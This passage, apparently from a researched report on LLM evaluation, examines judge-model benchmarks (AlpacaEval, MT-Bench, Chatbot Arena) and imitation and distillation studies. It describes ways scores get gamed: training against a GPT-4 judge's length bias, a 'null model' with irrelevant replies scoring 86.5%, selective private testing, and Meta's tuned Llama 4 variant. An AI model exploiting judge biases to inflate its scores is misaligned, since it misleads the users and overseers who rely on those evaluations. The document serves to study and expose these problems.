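| Xwin-LM-7B | 87.35% | 47.57% | 49.7 |

Xwin-LM-70B's win rate against Davinci-003 was 0.29 points higher than GPT-4's. That is a difference of two or three questions out of 805, which could easily be chance. But Xwin-LM's win rate against GPT-4 itself was 60.61%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the judge did prefer its answers.

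Other rows are hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of quality. ChatGPT won 17% of its comparisons with GPT-4, while the smallest Xwin-LM model won 48%, despite scoring 20 points lower than ChatGPT on MMLU. An October update to the Xwin-LM (2023) page lists win rates against GPT-4 of 59.83% for a new version of the 7-billion-parameter model and 70.36% for a new version of the 13-billion one. The smallest model in the family was then beating GPT-4 about as often as the largest had in September.

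An example on the model card suggests that length is one reason. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, GPT-4 gave the word *bonsoir* in a single sentence. Xwin-LM also gave the hours when people use it, the meaning of its two parts and a guide to pronouncing it. But length wasn't the only reason. In a riddle where someone lifts a plate off an apple and carries the plate to another room, Xwin-LM correctly answered that the apple stays behind, and GPT-4 did not.

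On tests with answer keys, Xwin-LM-70B scored only slightly higher than Davinci-003, the model it had beaten in almost 96% of comparisons. The model card lists their averages over four such tests as 71.8 and 70.9. Both results can be correct, but the win rate is poor evidence that Xwin-LM-70B had matched GPT-4.

Ni and colleagues later tested newer 70-billion-parameter models from the same project, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The best of them won 96.9% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, three percentage points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did. On MT-Bench, it averaged 7.90, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at 8.39 and GPT-4 at 9.18. A developer could therefore have advertised the same model as better than GPT-4 or as 86% of GPT-4, depending on the benchmark.

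Xwin-LM seems to have no published result from a large human vote. The closest comparison is Tülu 2, another fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 7.89 on MT-Bench. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on the site's first 130,000 votes, lists Tülu 2 and Yi-34B-Chat as the new best open models. Xwin-LM may well have been comparable to them, but that is a much weaker claim than surpassing GPT-4.

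### How training against a judge works

The Xwin-LM project used GPT-4 at almost every stage. In the version that Ni and colleagues describe, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 6,206 conversations with answers by GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 compare about 240,000 pairs of the resulting model's answers, and used its verdicts to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer GPT-4 will prefer. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a number $r(x, y)$, and training reduces the quantity

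$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability. The whole expression is close to zero when the reward model scores GPT-4's choice far above the other answer.

Next, the chatbot wrote 64 answers to each question in a new set, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer that the reward model scored highest. Finally, they trained it to avoid low-scoring answers. GPT-4 then judged the finished model. The reward model's scores rose in step with GPT-4's ratings on AlpacaEval, so training the chatbot for a higher reward score also raised its AlpacaEval score.

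This procedure improves a model only as far as the judge prefers better answers. Suppose that the judge's score for an answer is $J = Q + B$, where $Q$ is the answer's quality and $B$ comes from the judge's biases, such as a liking for length. Choosing the answer with the highest $J$ out of 64 favours a high $Q$ and a high $B$ alike. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, quality accounts for this share of the average gain in score:

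$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q) + \operatorname{Var}(B)}$$

If quality and the judge's bias vary equally across a model's 64 answers, half of the gain in score reflects better quality. The share is smaller if the answers are about equally accurate but differ a lot in length and tone. This is probably common, because a model that lacks a fact can still word its guess in many ways. The problem is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

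Ni and colleagues also checked what the training had changed. A single answer from the model scored higher after each stage, but the best of 64 answers stayed about as good as before. The model had learned to give reliably the kind of answers it could already give occasionally, which helps users but is different from gaining new abilities.

Ni and colleagues also found that a model trained on 16,000 of GPT-4's replies beat one trained on 19,000 of GPT-3.5's by 9.63 points on AlpacaEval. They thought that GPT-4's replies might be better training material, or that GPT-4 might favour models fine-tuned on its own output. Tatsu Lab warns of this second possibility on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page, and also warns that the judge may favour longer replies. The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, advises against using AlpacaEval in place of human evaluation for decisions such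 as whether to release a model.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length alone because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. After the ranking became popular, they found that developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression to the judge's existing verdicts, in which the probability that it prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

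$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first two symbols, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$, are the overall strengths of the two models. The middle term is for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Because $\tanh$ levels off, the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which affects some models more than others. The researchers calculate the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

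They tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates (in percent) for four of the six models against GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
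| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Without the correction, changing only one sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. The same change put Claude 2.1 well ahead of the June 2023 GPT-4. The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10. Asking for detail still raised the corrected win rates of five of the six models, perhaps because some of the longer answers were better.

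The correction mostly helped commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers. Open models trained on preferences fell furthest in rank. One of these, built on a base model from the French company Mistral, had a win rate of 34.9%, more than twice the 15.8% of the June 2023 GPT-4. Its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction, the two were nearly level, with the Mistral-based model at 30.0% and GPT-4 at 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

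Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is encouraging, but with so few models the improvement falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The correction also created a new loophole. When researchers cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the bad results to the short length. A safeguard reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

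*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every question. It reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had averaged 8.99 in June 2023. Anyone reading the replies would notice immediately, so developers are unlikely to have reached their scores this way. But the result shows that a high score doesn't prove a model answered the questions.

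Ordinary tuning can also produce misleading scores that are harder to notice. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of a model's behaviour and finds no correlation between them.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena as the standard to match, but developers can tune a model to human voters too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of the site's contests and 243 models. They found that a few large companies had been testing several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release in spring 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclose this in the paper.

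Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the team entered one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The site's operators replied that these scores lie within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who can choose between them can still publish the higher one.

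The margins for the two copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. By a rough calculation, if 27 identical copies each had equally few votes, luck would make the highest score about 22 points too high on average, enough to raise an expected win rate from 50% to 53%. The site's operators, now a company named Arena, estimate the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say it disappears as new votes come in.

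The paper's own estimates are larger and inconsistent. One summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions. Both come from simulations, and Arena makes the fair objection that the size of the effect depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

If a company chooses a version that voters really prefer, its advantage remains as new votes come in. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are fitting their models to the habits of one site's visitors, many of whom are software developers.

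"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether training on Arena data raises a model's win rate. It fine-tuned a small base model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. It then compared each version's answers with those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, but the MMLU scores of 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% showed no gain in knowledge. Arena points out that GPT-4o, not people, judged the answers, so the experiment is clearer evidence of tuning to the site's questions than of tuning to its voters.

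Access to such data was unequal. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper counts open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%) separately, and their combined share of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

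### Llama 4

The most public case of tuning a model to please voters came in April 2025. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison quotes, said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the site, by then called LMArena. But Meta released the weights of a different version.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when the site tested it (Tech Edition, *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

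Meta described the experimental model as a chat-optimised version, one of several it was trying out. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Even so, someone who downloaded Llama 4 because of the 1417 score got a different model from the one that was tested.

### Style controls and rules since then

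The site had already begun to correct its rankings for style in August 2024. Its ratings by then came from a Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once instead of updating after each contest as Elo does. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for the difference in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

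Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. The four $z$ values compare the answers' length, headings, bold text and lists, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of one of these features on voters. For length, $z$ depends on the difference divided by the total, so it is much larger for 40 tokens against 20 than for 520 against 500.

Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. The three researchers caution that a long answer may also be better, for example if it explains its reasoning, and that the regression can't fully separate length from quality.

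After Llama 4's release, Arena tried correcting its ranking for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the corrected ranking, the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and Grok-3 fell, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a company that publishes a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the model it tested. Arena also marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in. These rules address switched models and lucky scores, but a company can still test several versions privately, withdraw them, and pick whichever version voters like best. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score.

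Arena has continued to find biases in its votes. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it corrected for voters favouring the answer on the left in one type of contest. The following month, it added a ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. This ranking is based partly on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the resulting files.

These new measures have also had flaws. One scored how well a model fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score well. Arena changed the formula in September 2026 so that getting something right the first time also counts. In October, it began using a language-model judge instead of fixed rules to decide which of an agent's commands had failed.

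## Does training on a stronger model's answers pass on its abilities or only its style?

An imitation model, which is trained on a stronger model's answers, could please a judge by copying the style of those answers without learning the knowledge behind them. In May 2023, two months after the Vicuna announcement, Gudibande and colleagues tested this by comparing crowd workers' opinions of imitation models with the models' results on benchmarks that have answer keys.

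### What the False Promise study found

The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's older GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two LLaMA base models (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers. Their main training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. To test the effect of more data, they varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

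Crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. Two equally good models that tied on 30% of the questions would each get 65%. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

The imitation models did no better than their base models on the tests with answer keys. These were MMLU, the programming benchmark HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which tests knowledge of short facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. Adding imitation data left the scores flat or lowered them, while using a larger base model raised the scores steadily and also raised the human ratings.

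Training did change the style of the answers. The table compares them with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough idea of how close a perfect imitator could get.

| Measure | Base LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
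| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One published example is a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE. Both are methods of training a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program according to the reward each attempt earns, which makes the adjustments noisy. Actor-critic algorithms reduce the noise by adding a critic, a second component that estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged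 the whole answer inaccurate, but a crowd worker who had never studied machine learning could hardly have noticed.

### Six thousand short questions

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. The team showed ChatGPT five question-and-answer pairs at a time, drawn at random from ten Natural Questions examples, and asked for similar ones. This produced 6,000 new examples with answers of a few words. The table gives the Natural Questions scores of LLaMA models after different kinds of training. ChatGPT scored 31.

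| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the 6,000 examples raised the larger model's score by 7 points, out of the 11 that had separated it from ChatGPT, but training on the much bigger mix of conversations made the model worse.

Part of this difference comes from the format of the answers rather than knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an expected one, so a model that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs can lose points on facts it knows. The 6,000 examples can have covered only a small part of the facts tested, so much of the gain probably came from learning to give a bare name or date. The researchers also blamed the lower scores partly on a conflict between conversational training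 and the format of the benchmarks.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" explains the limits of imitation mainly by arguing that a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. LLaMA's original training covered about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest set of imitation data in the study. The paper also warns that imitation can make a model less truthful. If the training answers contain facts the base model never learned, the model practices stating things it has no basis for, and may continue to do so with new questions.

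Gudibande and colleagues note that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They also note that they used only simple ways of collecting data and trained only directly on the answers, so better methods might pass on more ability.

### A high mark from 3,000 conversations

Vicuna's developers ran a similar experiment with LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 varied ShareGPT conversations, each with at least three replies by GPT-4, and compared it with models trained on far more data.

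| Training data for LLaMA-7B | Tokens | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8M | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| First exchange of every conversation | 184M | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| All conversations in full | 370M | 6.00 | 47.1 |

GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, and 70.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Training on the 3,000 conversations therefore closed 62% of the gap to GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, but only 6% of the gap on MMLU. A developer who reported only the MT-Bench score could have presented a few days' work as a large advance.

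The last row conflicts with the False Promise study, which found no improvement from similar data. Training on all the conversations raised the MMLU score by 12 points, about a third of the way to GPT-3.5. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement, since Vicuna's developers made three passes over 370 million tokens and the False Promise study made one pass over at most 150 million. Some of the 12 points may also reflect practice at answering questions rather than new knowledge. The gain hardly showed in GPT-4's marks. GPT-4 gave the model with 47.1 on MMLU almost the same MT-Bench score as the one with 37.3.

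### What a judge's preference tracks

*Style Outweighs Substance* investigates whether judges neglect accuracy, using the ArenaHard questions, on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline. The researchers asked the judge to rate correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict, without specifying how much each quality should count. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Models that write well may also be right more often, so these figures alone don't show that the judges neglected accuracy.

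The researchers got more direct evidence by altering one model's answers on purpose. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone by 96%. A single error in a long answer may deserve a modest penalty, but few users would consider sarcasm seven times as bad as a false statement. (The judge here was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have caught more of the errors.)

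They then combined 19 existing benchmarks that have answer keys, about 152,000 test items in all, into separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows three fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, before and after further training on preferences between answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
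|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

In all three cases the judge's score rose while knowledge fell, so the score alone would not have revealed the loss. The changes in instruction following were within the margins of error. Safety improved substantially only for the Magpie model, which also had by far the largest gain in the judge's score.

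These results come from one judge benchmark and one set of preference data, and the researchers caution that other such benchmarks may behave differently. They also found that larger and more varied sets of ordinary fine-tuning examples improved all three objective scores, especially instruction following. This agrees with the gain from the full set of Vicuna conversations and is evidence against the view that fine-tuning changes only style.

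### Orca's reply

Mukherjee and colleagues, who developed Orca, agreed with the False Promise study that models such as Vicuna had picked up ChatGPT's style without its reasoning. The study had also said that broadly matching ChatGPT would take enormous datasets, far more varied than those available, and the Orca team set out to show that such data could be collected.

The Orca team took 5 million requests from the FLAN v2 collection and obtained ChatGPT's answers to all of them and GPT-4's answers to 1 million. To most requests they added an instruction that asked for detail or reasons, such as to think step by step or to explain as if to a five-year-old. One task asks which of two sentences is illogical, one saying that people in the desert look forward to a flood and the other that they look forward to rain. The answer in the original dataset takes two sentences. GPT-4's answer works through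 what each sentence implies and explains why floods do damage and why rain is welcome in a dry place. The team expected a small model to learn more from such steps than from a conclusion alone.

All this cost far more than the $300 spent training Vicuna. Collecting the answers took two weeks from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4, and training took 200 hours on 20 GPUs.

Orca's reply is persuasive because it relies on tests with answer keys, on which a confident tone earns nothing.

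| Test | Vicuna-13B | Orca-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |
| AGIEval | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |

Orca matched ChatGPT on the reasoning tasks and came within six points of it on the exams, but it scored far below GPT-4, the stronger of its two teacher models.

The tie with ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard depends on a single task. On puzzles about when a person could have done something, Orca scored 72.0 and ChatGPT only 35.6. Without that task, ChatGPT would lead by 49.5 to 48.7 on the other 22. Orca also tended to do worse where a task required knowledge of the world. It scored 67.2 to ChatGPT's 79.6 at deciding whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and 39.5 to 56.0 at spotting humorous changes to the names of artists, bands and films. Mukherjee and colleagues suspected that Orca simply knew too little about these subjects,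 which is what the False Promise study would predict. (Film recommendations were an exception, with Orca ahead by 78.3 to 55.4.)

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Orca was compared with GPT-4, Vicuna and two versions of GPT-3.5, but not with a LLaMA model trained on the same tasks with the original short answers. Orca was trained on a huge number of academic tasks, while Vicuna was trained on chats and often lost points for answering in the wrong format. The volume of data evidently helped, since a version of Orca trained only on GPT-4's million answers scored 37.2 on AGIEval, 4.5 points less than the full model.

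### Learning from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a preliminary version that the team first trained purely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and an automatic check rewarded correct final answers and the required format. During training, its responses grew longer, and it began to check its own steps and try other approaches. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

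DeepSeek then trained several smaller models on R1's output, a process called distillation. The company reported that the distilled models outperformed the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the training data contained 600,000 worked solutions, which DeepSeek selected by generating candidates and rejecting the bad ones.

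A typical ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave a conclusion and perhaps a short justification. R1's output also includes the false starts and corrections that led to the conclusion. A student model that imitates this text closely carries out a procedure for solving problems, so the distinction between style and ability is less clear than it was for Vicuna.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared solutions to AIME problems and found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in a distilled model's output but almost absent from that of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. These words could reflect a real change of approach or just be a habit. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the structure of the reasoning in the training examples mattered, while removing these keywords or training on incorrect solutions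 made little difference.

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect solutions in more detail. A small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 had correct final answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. The researchers trained some models only on the correct solutions and others only on the wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones and achieved 94.7% of their improvement over the base models.

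A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong solutions improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems it had trained on. With correct solutions, it reached 36.4%. If the model had mainly memorised answers, training on wrong ones should have lowered its score. But a solution that is wrong because of one arithmetic error can otherwise be sound, so the experiment doesn't show that the content of the solutions is irrelevant.

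In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on many solutions to several hundred problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved on other mathematics tests about as much as a model trained on 3,000 random problems. The solutions could hardly have taught it many new facts, so it had probably become better at using what it knew, though they do not rule out that some knowledge also transfers from the stronger model.

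The training on mathematics also raised scores in science and programming, but part of that gain probably came only from better formatting. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter base model scored 16.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The results for Llama 3.1 are more convincing because that model had already been trained to follow instructions. Its average over general knowledge, science and programming rose from 25.7 to 32.2 after training on correct solutions and to 31.3 after training on wrong ones.

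### Separating facts from skill

Ordinary benchmarks can't fully separate knowledge from reasoning, because most questions require both. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, therefore invented an artificial arithmetic. A "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. A model has to memorise the table because it can't work out a missing entry from the others. The "skill" is combining several lookups in the right order. The student model could already solve a chain such as $((a \circ b) \circ c) \circ d$, but not a branching problem such as $(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d)$, where it has to hold one result while it calculates another.

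The researchers gave one teacher five tables that the student had never seen, and taught another teacher to solve branching problems with familiar tables. They then trained students by on-policy distillation, a method that developers of leading models now use widely. The student writes its own answer, and at every token the training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. Averaged over four models, students of the teacher trained on branching problems solved 79% of branching problems of kinds they had never practised. Students of the teacher given the new tables answered only 13% of simple lookups in those tables correctly.

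The cause turned out to be the way the training measures the distance between the two models. If $P_T(y)$ and $P_S(y)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next token $y$, there are two common measures, both named after Kullback and Leibler:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_y P_T(y) \ln \frac{P_T(y)}{P_S(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_y P_S(y) \ln \frac{P_S(y)}{P_T(y)}$$

On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 98%, the student gives it 1%, and both put the remainder on the same wrong digit. The gradient of forward KL then pushes the student towards the correct digit about twelve times as hard as the gradient of reverse KL does. Under reverse KL, a student therefore learns a fact it doesn't know at all very slowly, but it doesn't have this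 problem with a skill it already partly has.

Switching to forward KL restored much of the missing knowledge. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters:

| What the teacher could add | Before distillation | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts (single lookups) | 0.1% | 10.9% | 54.1% |
| New skill (unfamiliar branching problems) | 1.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% |

For a Google model with 2 billion parameters, forward KL raised the score for new facts from 33% to 94%. Imitation models are usually fine-tuned on a teacher's text, which is closer to forward KL, so this training can teach them facts that the examples contain. But the five new tables held only 500 entries, and the student models were trained on questions about exactly those tables. A few tens of thousands of chat conversations cover only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's knowledge.

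Tang and Yang found a similar pattern with real questions, though the evidence is weaker. After reverse-KL distillation from a teacher that knew 85% of the answers to a set of questions about 2026, the student's score on them fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems. The factual teacher's student gained four problems on the same test, so some of the 13 may be due to chance.

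### Habits that come along

Models trained on a reasoning model's answers also pick up some unhelpful behaviour. *ReJump* (2025) found that these distilled models explored and verified more than their base models, but also overthought and forgot more. These habits may help in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, because it rewards trying many possibilities. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, they can make a distilled model do worse than its base model.

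Small models can copy the form of long reasoning without solving the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves or reconsider endlessly and never give a final answer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared models with people's sense of which problems are hard. The average correlation was 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 0.34 for the distilled ones, which had learned to write at length but not when a problem warranted it. A model needn't resemble people in this respect to be useful, but the result suggests that some of the copied reasoning is merely stylistic.

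Training on a stronger model's answers can also pass on its refusals and biases. The imitation models in the False Promise study became less toxic as they learned to decline offensive requests like ChatGPT. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of cases under harmless instructions, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models also leaked less private information. Either difference could come from the teacher or from the additional training.

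### How much of the 2023 conclusion remains

The finding about knowledge has held up well. Orca was weakest on some tasks that needed facts about the world. The student models in Tang and Yang's experiments learned new facts only when the training covered them and used a suitable method. A small model fine-tuned on general conversations with GPT-4 will still lack most of what GPT-4 knows, even if its answers sound just as confident.

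Imitation can raise scores on mathematics problems that the student has never seen, where an automatic check ignores tone and layout. The general claim that imitation passes on style but not reasoning ability is therefore now wrong. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for this, expecting better results from larger and more varied data and from stronger base models, but they overestimated how much data would be needed, at least for mathematics. Yu and colleagues got almost the same improvement from 500 problems with many solutions each as from 16,000 problems with a few each.

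The base model may explain much of the difference between 2023 and 2026. Yu and colleagues used Qwen and Llama 3.1 models, which are much stronger than the first LLaMA and had more knowledge to apply when trained to reason in new ways. Their experiments don't show how much R1's solutions would have improved the LLaMA-13B of 2023. They do make one part of the House chairmen's complaint more plausible. A developer who already has a good base model could gain real problem-solving ability, but much less general knowledge, by harvesting a rival's worked solutions.

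## On which tasks does a small fine-tuned model match GPT-4?

The strongest evidence that a small fine-tuned model can match GPT-4 comes from single tasks whose answers a program can check. Matching GPT-4 on one task is enough for a company that only needs its model to sort a million support messages a day. In an early example, a LLaMA model came close to ChatGPT after training on 6,000 short factual questions. Later studies have tried the same approach on dozens of tasks.

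### LoRA Land's 31 tasks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these comparisons, *LoRA Land*. They fine-tuned each of ten open models, with 2.5 to 8.5 billion parameters, separately for 31 tasks, which produced 310 models. For each task, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method QLoRA builds on, to train a small set of extra weights called an adapter. They work for Predibase, which sells fine-tuning, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they published the scores for every task.

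The abstract reports an average lead of 10 points over GPT-4. This figure uses the best of the ten models on each task, and those best scores average 75.6, compared with 66.1 for GPT-4. Averaged over all 310 models, the lead is only 2.7 points, partly because of Google's Gemma models, whose scores a software bug may have lowered. Choosing the best model for each task after seeing the scores explains little of the 10-point lead, since the best single base model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 74.2 across its 31 adapters.

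The table shows all six tasks on which GPT-4 stayed ahead, the one tie, and a selection of the other 24.

| Task | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 43.3 | 82.9 | −39.6 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 58.9 | 77.4 | −18.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.3 | 93.0 | −5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 91.5 | 94.7 | −3.2 |
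| Writing database queries | 89.8 | 90.9 | −1.1 |
| Yes/no knowledge questions | 90.9 | 91.1 | −0.2 |
| Classifying customer support calls | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 96.1 | 94.2 | +1.9 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 86.7 | 75.4 | +11.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.9 | 37.3 | +19.6 |
| Finding names in text | 98.9 | 74.2 | +24.7 |
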